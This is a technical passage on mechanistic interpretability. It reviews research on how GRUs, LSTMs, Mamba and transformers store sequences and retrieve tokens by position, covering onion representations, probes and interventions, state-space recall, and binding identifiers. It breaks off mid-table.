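Suppose the gates are at 0.5 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.02 for the third, and the candidate depends only on the current token. The first token enters at a strength of 0.5, and the later updates reduce it to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.98 = 0.44$. The second ends at 0.098 and the third at 0.02. With a constant gate of 0.5, the latest token would be the strongest. Because the gates close over the sequence here, the first token is the strongest and each later one is several times weaker than the one before.

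A toy example with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 shows how a network can read such a state. Let the token vectors be $(1,0)$ for *fig*, $(0,1)$ for *apple*, $(-1,0)$ for *plum* and $(0,-1)$ for *pear*. After *fig apple plum*, the state is

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.01\,(-1,0) = (0.99,\; 0.10).$$

The network chooses an output by taking the dot product of the state with each token vector and picking the token with the highest result. It then receives that token as input and subtracts the token's vector, scaled for that position, from the state.

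| Output step | State | Highest score | Vector to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.99, 0.10) | fig, 0.99 | 1 × (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.01, 0.10) | apple, 0.10 | 0.1 × (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−0.01, 0) | plum, 0.01 | 0.01 × (−1, 0) |

A score of 0.01 is enough to select *plum* because only the ranking matters. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. It also works for repeated tokens. *Fig fig plum* gives the state $(1.09, 0)$, and subtracting *fig* at scale 1 leaves $(0.09, 0)$, where *fig* again scores highest. The state takes two dimensions, whereas storing three two-dimensional vectors in separate slots would take six.

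Noise affects the later tokens most. If an error adds 0.02 to the first dimension, the network still outputs *fig* and *apple*, but this leaves $(0.01, 0)$, so it then outputs *fig* instead of *plum*. An error of 0.2 leaves $(0.19, 0.10)$ after the first step, so the second output is *fig* instead of *apple*. Because the network then subtracts *fig* instead of *apple* at scale 0.1, it is left with $(0.09, 0.10)$, and the third output is *apple*.

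The scales can shrink more slowly than tenfold. If each is $\gamma$ times the one before, all the later tokens together have at most

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

of the strength of the first. This is below 1 when $\gamma$ is below one half, so with token vectors at right angles the first token always wins. Csordás and colleagues built a small network with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.4, which trained only its token vectors and output layer. All five runs repeated every validation list correctly.

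At that rate, the ninth token has a scale of only 0.00066. The researchers found that GRUs could use onion representations even in bf16, a 16-bit format in which numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. A single dimension with a value near 1 could not register the ninth token. They suggest that many dimensions carry the same token, which would let the network combine them to recover small differences.

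### Changing one layer of the onion

To test the onion hypothesis on trained GRUs, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token by adding a scaled difference of two vectors to the state:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b .$$

Here $j$ is the position, and $e$ is a table of token vectors trained for this purpose, separate from the GRU's own table. The parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ each have one value per dimension of the state. To change *apple* to *pear* in second place in the toy example, we add $0.1 \times (0,-2)$ to the state. The state becomes $(0.99, -0.10)$, and the network outputs *fig pear plum*.

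On the trained GRUs, this worked 83% of the time with 48 dimensions and 87% with 64. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which prevents the intervention from learning how fast the scale decays, it worked only 21% of the time. The onion test and the pair test both change one token at a time, so the number of tokens changed does not explain why the pair test succeeds only 1% of the time. However, the researchers supply the old token for the onion intervention to subtract, while a subspace swap has to overwrite whatever is there.

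The researchers also trained probes to recover the list from the final state of the 64-dimensional GRUs. A linear probe that output all the tokens at once got 1% of lists right, and one with a hidden layer got 4%. A newly trained GRU decoder got 98% with feedback and 25% without it. Another probe got 97% by repeatedly outputting the strongest token and subtracting it at a learned scale.

The probes that Csordás and colleagues trained without feedback did badly at decoding onion representations. They conclude that decoding without feedback is impossible, but this doesn't follow. The peeling probe receives only the state, so a large enough ordinary network could in principle carry out the same subtractions internally.

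### The effect of feedback and size

As a control, the researchers trained GRUs that received only blank inputs while repeating the list. The table compares the success rates of all three interventions, in percent.

| Dimensions | Feedback: position | Feedback: pair | Feedback: onion | No feedback: position | No feedback: pair | No feedback: onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
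| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 37 | 95 | 41 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The pair intervention succeeded 95% of the time on networks with 64 dimensions and no feedback. The method can therefore find subspaces in a state of this size, so its failure on the networks with feedback is evidence that they arrange their tokens differently.

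The control also qualifies the researchers' explanation of why onion representations appear. They argue that separate subspaces require a network to distinguish a direction for every combination of symbol and position, 270 in all, while an onion requires only 30, so it fits more easily into a small state. But the 64-dimensional networks without feedback also repeated every list correctly, so a state of that size has room for a linear arrangement. Even 45 dimensions would be enough in principle, five for each position, because five dimensions with two values each can distinguish 32 symbols. A small state seems to make an onion more likely, and feedback makes it usable, but a network with 64 dimensions does not need one.

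The onion intervention also worked on large networks with a subspace for each position, including those without feedback, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues explain that the gates in all these networks start open and then close in order, so a smooth decay with a different rate in each dimension can imitate the sharper gates of a large network.

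This flexibility comes from the formula for $s_j$. If every dimension decays at the same rate, *apple*'s vector in second place is an exact multiple of its vector in first place. If the rates differ, the direction also changes with position, and the state could come close to having separate subspaces. The evidence for onions in the small networks is that an onion intervention succeeds while linear probes and subspace swaps fail. In the 512- and 1,024-dimensional networks, the linear methods also work, so there is no need to assume an onion.

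### What counts as a linear representation

Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in their internal vectors. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the term, many of them to justify linear probes or other linear tools. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some features do. The onion contradicts only the strong version. No single case can refute the weak one, because it allows for features without a linear direction.

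They propose that any claim should specify a model, a place inside it, a feature and a set of inputs. How well a linear probe can read the token at a given position from the final state depends on the size of the GRU. A probe recovered the whole list 99% of the time with 1,024 dimensions and 1% with 64. It also depends on the feature. During output, "next token to repeat" is linearly readable even in the small networks, because the GRU's output layer is linear. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at labelling pieces black or white, but reached 99% accuracy when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

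The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, separate several claims that go by the same name, including that changing a feature always adds the same vector, that the whole state is a weighted sum of feature vectors, and that a linear function can read the feature from the state. They do not discuss the GRU study, but the toy example satisfies the first two claims and fails the third. Replacing *apple* with *pear* in second place always adds $(0,-0.2)$, and the state is a sum of scaled token vectors. But a linear function that reads the second token must ignore the first. To do that, it must give all the token vectors the same value, so it cannot distinguish between second tokens either.

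Tensor products have the same limit when positions outnumber role dimensions. An onion is a tensor product with one-dimensional roles, here 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and no linear readout can separate roles that are multiples of one another. Peeling can still separate the tokens because they are discrete. Once the network has identified the first token, it can subtract it exactly. McCoy and colleagues' 60-dimensional GRUs probably did not reverse lists this way, since an approximation of them needed six role dimensions for lists of up to six digits.

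Yao and colleagues also warn that claims about a vector's length depend on the choice of coordinates. This problem does not affect the toy onion, because any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the ratio between the lengths of two vectors that point the same way.

### How much a non-linear intervention can prove

Researchers who use non-linear interventions need to limit how flexible those interventions can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites the onion as evidence for non-linear storage, but proves that interchange interventions are uninformative when the non-linear maps are unrestricted. For any network and algorithm that solve the same task, some map makes the network appear to follow the algorithm. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, including that no two inputs produce the same internal vector.

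The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the correct one of two names. Interventions through these maps still matched the predictions of a simple algorithm 100% of the time.

The onion intervention is far more restricted than those maps. Its form is fixed in advance, and with 64 dimensions it has 2,176 numbers to learn, fewer than the roughly 2,700 free parameters of the rotation and assignment. It can also fail, and reached only 41% for the 64-dimensional networks without feedback. Sutter and colleagues' result is therefore a weak objection to the onion finding in small GRUs, though it would be a stronger one to a search that kept trying more flexible maps until one worked.

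*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new kind of sparse autoencoder in response to the onion and similar findings. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned feature vectors, and usually selects them all in one step. The new version selects the best-matching feature, subtracts it and searches what remains, much as a GRU peels an onion. Each selection is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends on earlier selections, so the whole procedure is non-linear.

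The method was tested on artificial data and on vision and vision-language models, but not on recurrent networks. It would fail to decode some onion representations because it subtracts everything along the selected feature. For *fig fig plum*, it would remove both copies of *fig* at once, along with *plum*, which lies on the same line. The GRU avoids this by subtracting only the amount that belongs to the current position.

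### Later work on recurrent memory

No direct replication of the GRU study seems to have appeared by September 2026. Lee and colleagues still list it as the only source for onion representations in their survey from that month. Csordás and colleagues expect similar storage in LSTMs and think it possible in transformers and state-space models, but they tested only GRUs.

The closest later experiments are in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026), where networks read a number at each step and must output the number from $k$ steps earlier. As in Frady and colleagues' networks, each linear update multiplies the old state by a matrix $W$, so a number that entered along the vector $w$ lies along $W^s w$ after $s$ steps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, with $d$ inputs per step and a delay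 of $k$, the network must keep $d(k+1)$ combinations of input and age available to avoid dropping any. These correspond to the 270 combinations of symbol and position in the repeat task.

With two dimensions, the linear networks learned to rotate and shrink old numbers, which spiral towards zero. Networks whose output layer turns negative values into zero can rotate the numbers that are not due for output into the half of the plane where that layer gives zero, so these numbers do not disturb the current output.

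In these networks, unlike in an onion representation, the direction of a stored number changes with its age. The networks also receive no feedback, so they have no outputs to subtract. This fits the GRU results, in which networks without feedback mostly used separate subspaces. But the tasks differ in too many other ways for Sharma and colleagues' results to confirm or contradict the onion finding.

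### Recall in order and lookup by index

The repeat task requires the tokens in the same order every time, so a network never has to use a number to select a position. In an onion, only the strongest token is easy to read. If the number 3 follows *fig apple plum pear lime*, the network has to remove *fig* and *apple* before it can read *plum*. The GRUs in the study removed tokens by outputting them and receiving them back as input. A network could write out the list up to the requested position, but later positions would take more steps. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion suits recall in forward or reverse order but does not provide access to arbitrary positions.

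Separate subspaces are better suited to index lookup because every token is available at once. A network would still have to learn to use the index to choose a subspace, and the repeat task doesn't require this because its tokens are always produced in order. The repeat task's lists also had at most nine tokens, while the recurrent models that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on index lookup had trouble with lists of more than 100.

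## What recurrent language models can recall by position

Recurrent language models read hundreds or thousands of tokens and learn to predict the next word, which seldom depends on an earlier word's number in the sequence. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether a pretrained recurrent model, given a list followed by a number, can return the token at that position. They have tested related abilities, such as noticing word order or finding an item by name, so the evidence on lookup by position is indirect.

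### Word order in LSTM language models

LSTMs were the standard language models before transformers. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) studied how a trained LSTM uses earlier words. Without changing the model, the researchers shuffled, replaced or dropped words beyond some distance in its input and measured how much perplexity rose. On two standard datasets, the model used about 200 tokens of context. Shuffling words within short stretches mattered only in about the last 20 tokens, and the order of words more than about 50 tokens back made almost no difference.

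The LSTM used the identity of words between 50 and 200 tokens back, but not their order. Khandelwal and colleagues describe this distant context as a rough topic. The experiment measured only what the model used to predict ordinary text, so the LSTM's state could also have contained order information that did not help predict the next word.

When a list is repeated, a model can use the order of the first copy to predict the words in the second. In their 2022 paper *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen gave language models English text in which a list of nouns appeared twice. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word, and took a fall in surprisal from the first list to the second as evidence of retrieval. For example, if the probability of *plum* rose from 1/1,024 in the first list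 to 1/4 in the second, its surprisal would fall from 10 bits to 2.

The transformers retrieved both the nouns and their order. The LSTM's retrieval was weaker, and was limited to the first nouns in the list and to short stretches of text between the lists. It was no better when the nouns kept their order, but it improved when they were related in meaning, which again suggests that the LSTM stored a gist.

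As with copying, the transformers could succeed without retrieving nouns by position, because an induction head could use each noun as a cue for the next. The LSTM result is better evidence about position, because a model that ignores the order of a list cannot reliably return its third item.

### Fixed offsets from a short convolution

Mamba and several other recent recurrent models have a component that standard LSTMs lack. Before each layer updates its state, it passes its input through a short convolution, a weighted sum over the last $w$ tokens:

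$$\tilde e_t = \sum_{j=0}^{w-1} C_j \odot e_{t-j}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the token's vector at that layer and $C_j$ holds the learned weights for the token $j$ places back. If $C_2$ is 1 in some dimensions and the other weights there are 0, then at *pear* in *fig apple plum pear lime*, those dimensions contain *apple*'s values. The copy is exact whatever the tokens are. Fixed-offset attention heads play the same role in transformers. Mamba's convolution is usually four tokens wide, so each layer has direct access to the current token and the three before it.

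Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove how much depends on that width. In their task, each step $s$ brings a vector $x_s$ and a number $y_s$. The number depends on the vector from $K$ steps earlier:

$$y_s = x_{s-K} \cdot \theta + \text{noise}.$$

The model must predict the next number without knowing the fixed vector $\theta$. To learn about $\theta$, it has to pair each number with the right earlier vector. Arda and colleagues measure regret, the model's total error in excess of the best possible predictor's.

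If the convolution of a one-layer state-space model covers $K$ tokens or fewer, regret grows in proportion to the number of predictions, however large the state. The state summarizes the past vectors, but the layer cannot match each one with its number. A convolution that covers $K+1$ tokens is enough to solve the problem, provided the state is large enough to store the estimate of $\theta$. One layer of linear attention also fails at any width. Two layers succeed, because the first can use its positional encoding to fetch the vector from $K$ steps back and the second can combine the pairs.

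For short lags, the state-space model needs less memory than attention. It stores the last $K$ vectors and a state of fixed size. To match it, an attention model of fixed depth needs a context that grows with the square root of the number of predictions. The attention model uses the extra memory to estimate $\theta$ from a long run of noisy evidence. Both models need about $K$ stored vectors to reach back $K$ steps.

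To check the result on practical models, Arda and colleagues trained small transformers and Mamba-2 models on a related task with a lag of 16, and scored them from 0 (no use of the history) to 1 (the best possible predictor). One-layer transformers stayed near 0. Two-layer transformers improved only once the first layer could attend to 17 tokens, and Mamba-2 models improved only once their convolution was 17 tokens wide. Among models that scored above 0.8, the transformer that used the least memory needed 5.2 times as much as the Mamba-2 model that used the least. These scores come from the best of several training runs, so they reflect what the models can do more than how reliably they learn it.

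Adding a second layer did not lower the threshold for Mamba-2, although two convolutions of width 9 could together reach 16 tokens back. The second layer did help simpler state-space models with constant decay. A pretrained Mamba with 64 layers and convolutions of width 4 could in principle reach 192 tokens back by chaining the convolutions, but these experiments do not show whether it learns to.

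### Distance in a decaying state

For tokens beyond the convolution's reach, a Mamba layer has only its state. The update is

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t .$$

$A$ is negative, so the exponential is a factor below 1 that weakens the old state. The number $\Delta_t$ is the selection gate, which the layer computes from the current token. A large gate nearly replaces the old state with the current token, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged. By step $t$, later updates have multiplied whatever token $j$ wrote by

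$$e^{A(\Delta_{j+1} + \Delta_{j+2} + \cdots + \Delta_t)} .$$

If the gate is constant, a token's strength in Mamba's state depends only on its age. With $A = -1$ and a gate of 0.1, the token keeps 61% of its strength after five steps and 14% after twenty. But Mamba's gates vary with the tokens, so a token's strength also depends on which tokens came after it. A single later token with a gate of 2 weakens it as much as those twenty steps do.

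Even with constant decay, a recurrent model can't easily pick out the token at one exact distance. Suppose one dimension keeps 90% of its contents at each step and another keeps 80%. Subtracting the second from the first gives a response that is highest for the token six places back, at 0.2693. The response is 0.2628 for the token five places back and 0.2686 for the one seven places back, so it barely distinguishes the three. Combining many decay rates can produce a sharper peak, but only with large weights of opposite sign, which also magnify errors.

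Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fixed-Point RNNs* that input-dependent gates also favour recent tokens. They consider a one-dimensional state with random inputs. The expected time before this state loses 1% or more of its contents in a single step shrinks exponentially with the square of the weight that makes the decay depend on the input.

Decay arises partly because training favours it. Arda and colleagues trained one-layer models on two estimation tasks. When all past evidence should have counted equally, Mamba-2 learned to give older evidence less weight and had 1.9 times the transformer's regret. When recent evidence should have counted more, the transformer learned weights that were too even and had 4.3 times Mamba-2's regret. Initialising each model to favour the opposite pattern closed most of both gaps.

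### The cost of matching content

A model cannot use a fixed offset to find an item whose distance back varies. Arda and colleagues study this case by attaching a key to each vector and making each number depend on the most recent earlier vector with the same key. The $R$ keys appear in a new random order in every cycle, so the matching vector can be anywhere from 1 to $2R-1$ steps back.

Softmax attention can solve this with a width proportional to $\log R$. The state-space models in the proof, whose first layer has sigmoid gates, need a total state size at least proportional to $R/\log R$, because they must keep a separate candidate for every key. Unlike lower bounds derived by counting bits, this bound holds even if each number in the state has unlimited precision. In experiments with 8 to 128 keys, two-layer transformers reached a score of 0.8 with a total head width of 10 to 24, while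 the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply with the number of keys.

A state-space model therefore needs few resources to recall the token at a fixed offset, but many more to choose among many stored items. Index lookup is closer to the second case when the index comes after the list, because the model has to keep the whole list available until it reads the index.

### Position vectors as lookup keys

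Content matching can find a token by its position if each token carries a vector that marks its place. Movahedi and colleagues suggest that a recurrent model could copy a list this way. Their model repeats a simple recurrence, which updates each dimension separately, until its output settles. The result is equivalent to a recurrence that mixes all the dimensions.

In the proposed mechanism, one layer adds position vectors $p_1, p_2, p_3$ to the tokens of a list and starts again from $p_1$ at the copy marker:

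| Input | fig | apple | plum | copy marker | fig | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added vector | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ |
| Output | – | – | – | fig | apple | plum |

At the marker, the next layer finds an earlier token with $p_1$, which is *fig*. The model outputs *fig*, which becomes its next input. That input comes with $p_2$, so the layer finds *apple*.

The layer that adds the vectors must produce $p_1$ again at the marker even though its state has changed since *fig*. Movahedi and colleagues find that, in a recurrence without decay, this requires the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$, which control writing and reading, to depend on the previous state as well as the current token.

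They then trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings twice as long, varying which parts of the recurrence could depend on the previous state.

| Parts that depend on the previous state | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Decay and mixing between dimensions | 55% |
| Writing and reading ($B_t$ and $C_t$) | 81% |
| All four | 94% |

The large gain from $B_t$ and $C_t$ fits the proposal, but Movahedi and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis and did not look for position vectors inside the trained models. The gain could also come from matching short runs of tokens, as transformers do when copying, because the previous state contains information about the previous token. Test strings with repeated runs, like those Jelassi and colleagues used, could distinguish the two explanations.

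Index lookup would need one more step than copying. For copying, the marker only has to restart the sequence of vectors. To look up the third token, the model would have to produce $p_3$ directly from the number 3, as the construction for a transformer of logarithmic width does.

### Which words Mamba's state contains

In pretrained Mamba models, some earlier words remain readable from the recurrent state when they are hard to find in the residual stream. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, read both with a Jacobian lens. The lens is a linear map that estimates how a small change in an internal vector would change the model's final vectors, averaged over 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia text. The model's output layer then turns the mapped vector into a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

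One prompt was a question about which country borders the state where the Space Needle stands, without naming Seattle. At layer 28 of Mamba-2, the lens ranked *Seattle* first in the recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, *Seattle* fell out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. For a question about the emerald birthstone, *May* became readable in the residual stream near the end but never entered the top 100 in the recurrent state. The model still answered correctly.

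On a larger set of questions with an unstated intermediate step, the lens recovered the missing concept best when it combined the residual stream and the state. For Mamba-2, the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.475 from the residual stream, 0.557 from the state and 0.679 from both.

Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far were among the lens's top five at any layer. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the list, when the models had read 60 to 80 words. For the models with a recurrent state, the residual figures are the reported totals minus the state counts.

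| Model | Words readable from the state | Words readable from the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Mamba-3, 1.5B | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Pythia, 2.8B, a transformer | no recurrent state | 2.1 |

The Mamba states yielded about a tenth of the words. These counts depend heavily on the method, so they do not measure total memory. When the researchers read only some of Mamba-1's layers, they found 0.3 words instead of 7.5, and another way of decomposing the same state found 18.7. Pythia may still have held the list despite its low count, because the lens does not read a transformer's stored keys and values.

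The list experiment tests which words are present, not their positions, so a high rank for *plum* does not show that it was the third word. Wang and Reid saved only the number of words that the lens found, so their results do not show whether it found more words from the start or the end of the list.

A word can be readable from a model's state without affecting its answer. Removing up to ten lens directions at a time from Mamba-2's state left all 37 initially correct answers intact. In other trials, the researchers changed the state to try to replace the model's answer with another word from the same category, such as *Brazil* for *Canada*. The new word entered Mamba-2's top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials, but never did so after random changes of the same size. The state can therefore influence what the model predicts next, but the removal trials gave no evidence that Mamba-2 needed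 those particular directions for its answers.

### Misleading probes on the final state

Other ways of reading the state can recover almost no information from it. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, took the state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model at the end of each sentence and trained a probe to judge whether the sentence was grammatical. The probe labelled all 1,043 test sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not. A probe on the average of the layer's outputs did better, and its judgements had a correlation of 0.25 with the correct labels.

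The state vectors of different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Wagh and Singh conclude that the probe had nothing to learn from because its inputs were almost identical. Two of their other results show that this explanation is incomplete. The same kind of state vector supported 79% accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, which would be impossible if the vectors carried no information about the sentence. The sentence vectors of RoBERTa, a transformer they used for comparison, had an average similarity of 0.9985, but its probe still reached a correlation of 0.27 on grammaticality.

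Vectors can have high cosine similarity because they all share a large component. The vectors $(100, 1, 0)$ and $(100, 0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.9999, but they point in opposite directions after we subtract their average. Such a small difference can identify a token if the layer that reads the state is sensitive to it.

Wagh and Singh also averaged each layer's state before probing it. The state in this model is a matrix with 16 columns, and they replaced each row with its mean. In a two-column example, the rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ would both become 2. Averaging therefore removes information about which column held which value, including the arrangement of two tokens if the model stored them in different columns.

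In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Mamba-2 models a list of names and professions. They trained probes on the full state matrix, flattened rather than averaged, after the requested entry, and the probes could identify that person's profession from among 20. A failed probe on an averaged state is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost information about a token.

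### Retrieval failures with room to spare

Yarden and colleagues investigated why Mamba often fails to find an entry even when the prompt specifies in advance which one to find. In their main task, the prompt contained a name, then a phonebook, then a request for that person's number. Because the name came first, the model needed to store only one ten-digit number.

Limited state size is unlikely to explain these failures. The numbers in a phonebook of 150 entries amount to about 5,000 bits, while the state of a single layer in the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, holds about a million values. Accuracy nevertheless fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the requested entry more than doubled accuracy on long phonebooks. The model could already have worked out from the name which entry was requested, but the flag put that information next to the entry.

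The selection gates explain most of the difference. Yarden and colleagues recorded the gates at the ten digits of the requested number in the flagged prompt, then inserted those values while the model read the unflagged prompt. This raised accuracy almost to the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the ten gates by a large enough constant made retrieval nearly perfect, while shrinking them brought accuracy close to zero. The state can therefore hold the number, and the later layers can read it, if the gates allow it to be written to the state.

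The gates fail because they get the relevant information too late. Each layer computes its gate from the current token's vector at that layer, so the gate can pick out the requested entry only if that vector already encodes the match with the name. A linear probe could tell requested entries from others after one or two layers with the flag, but without it the probe's accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten. The gates took several more layers to reflect the difference, but the state updates that mattered most for the answer were in the early and middle layers. Some of those layers therefore wrote to their states before their gates could distinguish the requested entry from the rest.

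The phonebook experiments test content-based retrieval, since a name identifies the entry. Index lookup would put a similar demand on the gates if the position number came before the sequence, because the model's count would have to reach each layer's gate before that layer processed the requested token. The experiments do not show whether a pretrained Mamba could count quickly enough.

### Serial recall in seven language models

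Recurrent language models also favour tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, a preference that researchers usually associate with induction heads. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which one token recurred several times among random tokens and appeared once more at the end. They measured the probability that a model gave to each token that had followed an earlier occurrence. If *fig* was followed by *kiwi* the first time, *mango* the second and *date* the third, a model with this preference should favour those three after the final *fig*. Averaging over about 5,000 random prompts removed any effect of the particular tokens.

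They tested four transformers (from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families) and three models that they class as state-space or recurrent: Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and RecurrentGemma. All seven favoured the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the repeated token, but the preference was often weak. With three earlier occurrences, Mamba gave each follower a probability of roughly 1%, far above chance but far below the one third that each would get if the three split all the probability equally. RecurrentGemma gave each roughly 10%.

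This recall was strongest for followers near the end of the prompt in Mistral, near the beginning in Falcon-Mamba, and near both ends in RecurrentGemma. No positional pattern distinguished the transformers from the other models. But the cue was always the repeated token, so the models were retrieving by content, with a bias towards certain positions.

RecurrentGemma is weak evidence about recurrence because it combines recurrent layers with attention over the most recent 2,048 tokens. The prompts fit inside that window, so attention may have retrieved the tokens. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba have no attention layers, so their results show that a recurrent state can support recall by position.

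In a second experiment, the models had to choose between several tokens that had followed the same token. The prompt contained five three-token episodes separated by 200 random tokens. All five episodes had the same middle token, but each had its own first and final tokens. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, repeated. The transformers and RecurrentGemma usually gave the highest probability to the right final token. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, particularly for episodes near the end. Bajaj and colleagues say in summary that retrieval is weakest in the middle of the prompt, which does not match their description of these two models. The experiment would test recall by position only if the prompt identified an episode by its number instead of repeating its tokens.

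The researchers then looked for the parts of the recurrent models that produce serial recall. They ranked each layer's channels, the separate dimensions of its output, by how strongly the correct prediction depended on them, as measured by the prediction's gradient. Removing the top 5% cut recall by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. The gap was smaller in RecurrentGemma, where recall fell by 68% for the top channels and 43% for random ones. These channels matter for the prediction, but the ranking would also pick out channels that only pass on an answer retrieved elsewhere in the model.

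## Retrieval by order of mention in pretrained transformers

A pretrained transformer can use position even when a question doesn't mention it. Suppose the context is *Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.* and the question is "What does Bob eat?" The model can search for the fact that contains *Bob*, which is content-based retrieval. It can also use the name only to find the fact's order of mention, which is its rank among the facts in the context, and then read the food in the second fact.

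Order of mention is different from token position. Adding *Most days* to the start of the text moves *pear* to a later token position, but Bob's fact is still the second one mentioned.

### Binding and ordering identifiers

A model that reads several facts of the same kind has to keep track of which items belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call this the binding problem. In their main task, the text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must answer which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model adds matching labels to the vectors of the two items in a pair. For pair number $k$, with person $e$ and country $a$, the vectors are

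$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The labels $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are binding identifiers, which depend on the pair's number $k$ but not on the person or the country. To answer a question about a person, the model looks for the country with the matching identifier.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second identifiers by averaging over many texts. They used this difference to swap the identifiers of the two countries in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the swap bound each person to the wrong country. Swapping the identifiers of the two people had the same effect. Swapping both pairs brought accuracy back to at least 97%. This is strong evidence for the proposal, because two edits that only damaged the vectors would not cancel out.

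They also shifted the rotary positions of the two people step by step until the positions were swapped, and the predictions hardly changed. When the model answers, it therefore binds the pairs by something already in the residual stream rather than by their token positions.

Binding identifiers have an order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts that place seven objects in seven boxes and looked for the directions along which the vectors of the box labels varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the labels lined up along one such direction in their order of mention. Dai and colleagues call this rank the ordering identifier.

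They then moved the first box's vector along that direction. In one text, the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. The model's answer for the contents of Box Z changed to the stone after one step and to the map after two. The control was approximate, and some steps repeated or skipped an object.

Prakash and colleagues later described how a model could use such identifiers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) summarises their account in two stages. As the model reads, it attaches an ordering identifier such as "third" to each possible answer. When it reaches the question, it computes which rank is needed and attends to the answer with that identifier. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Prakash and colleagues found this process in Llama 3 70B, on stories in which the model had to track the characters' beliefs.

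### Three ways to find the answer

Most of this evidence comes from short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups such as *Tim loves tea* and found that rank alone could not explain the models' answers. They distinguish three mechanisms, which differ in what the last token's vector contains just before the model retrieves the answer.

In the positional mechanism, that vector contains the rank of the relevant group. In the lexical mechanism, it contains the item named in the question. For "What does Tim love?", attention uses *Tim* to find a token that carries a record of *Tim*. *Tea* can carry this record because it comes after *Tim* in the text, just as an induction head relies on a token's record of the previous token. In the reflexive mechanism, the vector contains a pointer to the answer itself, which attention uses to find the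 answer in the list.

A pointer to the answer is useful because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is *Tim*, which comes before the first *tea* and so cannot carry a record of it. *Tea* can instead carry a pointer back to *Tim*. When the question repeats *tea*, the model copies the pointer from the first *tea* and passes it to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find *Tim*.

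To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts for which each mechanism would lead to a different answer. One pair uses the following groups.

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
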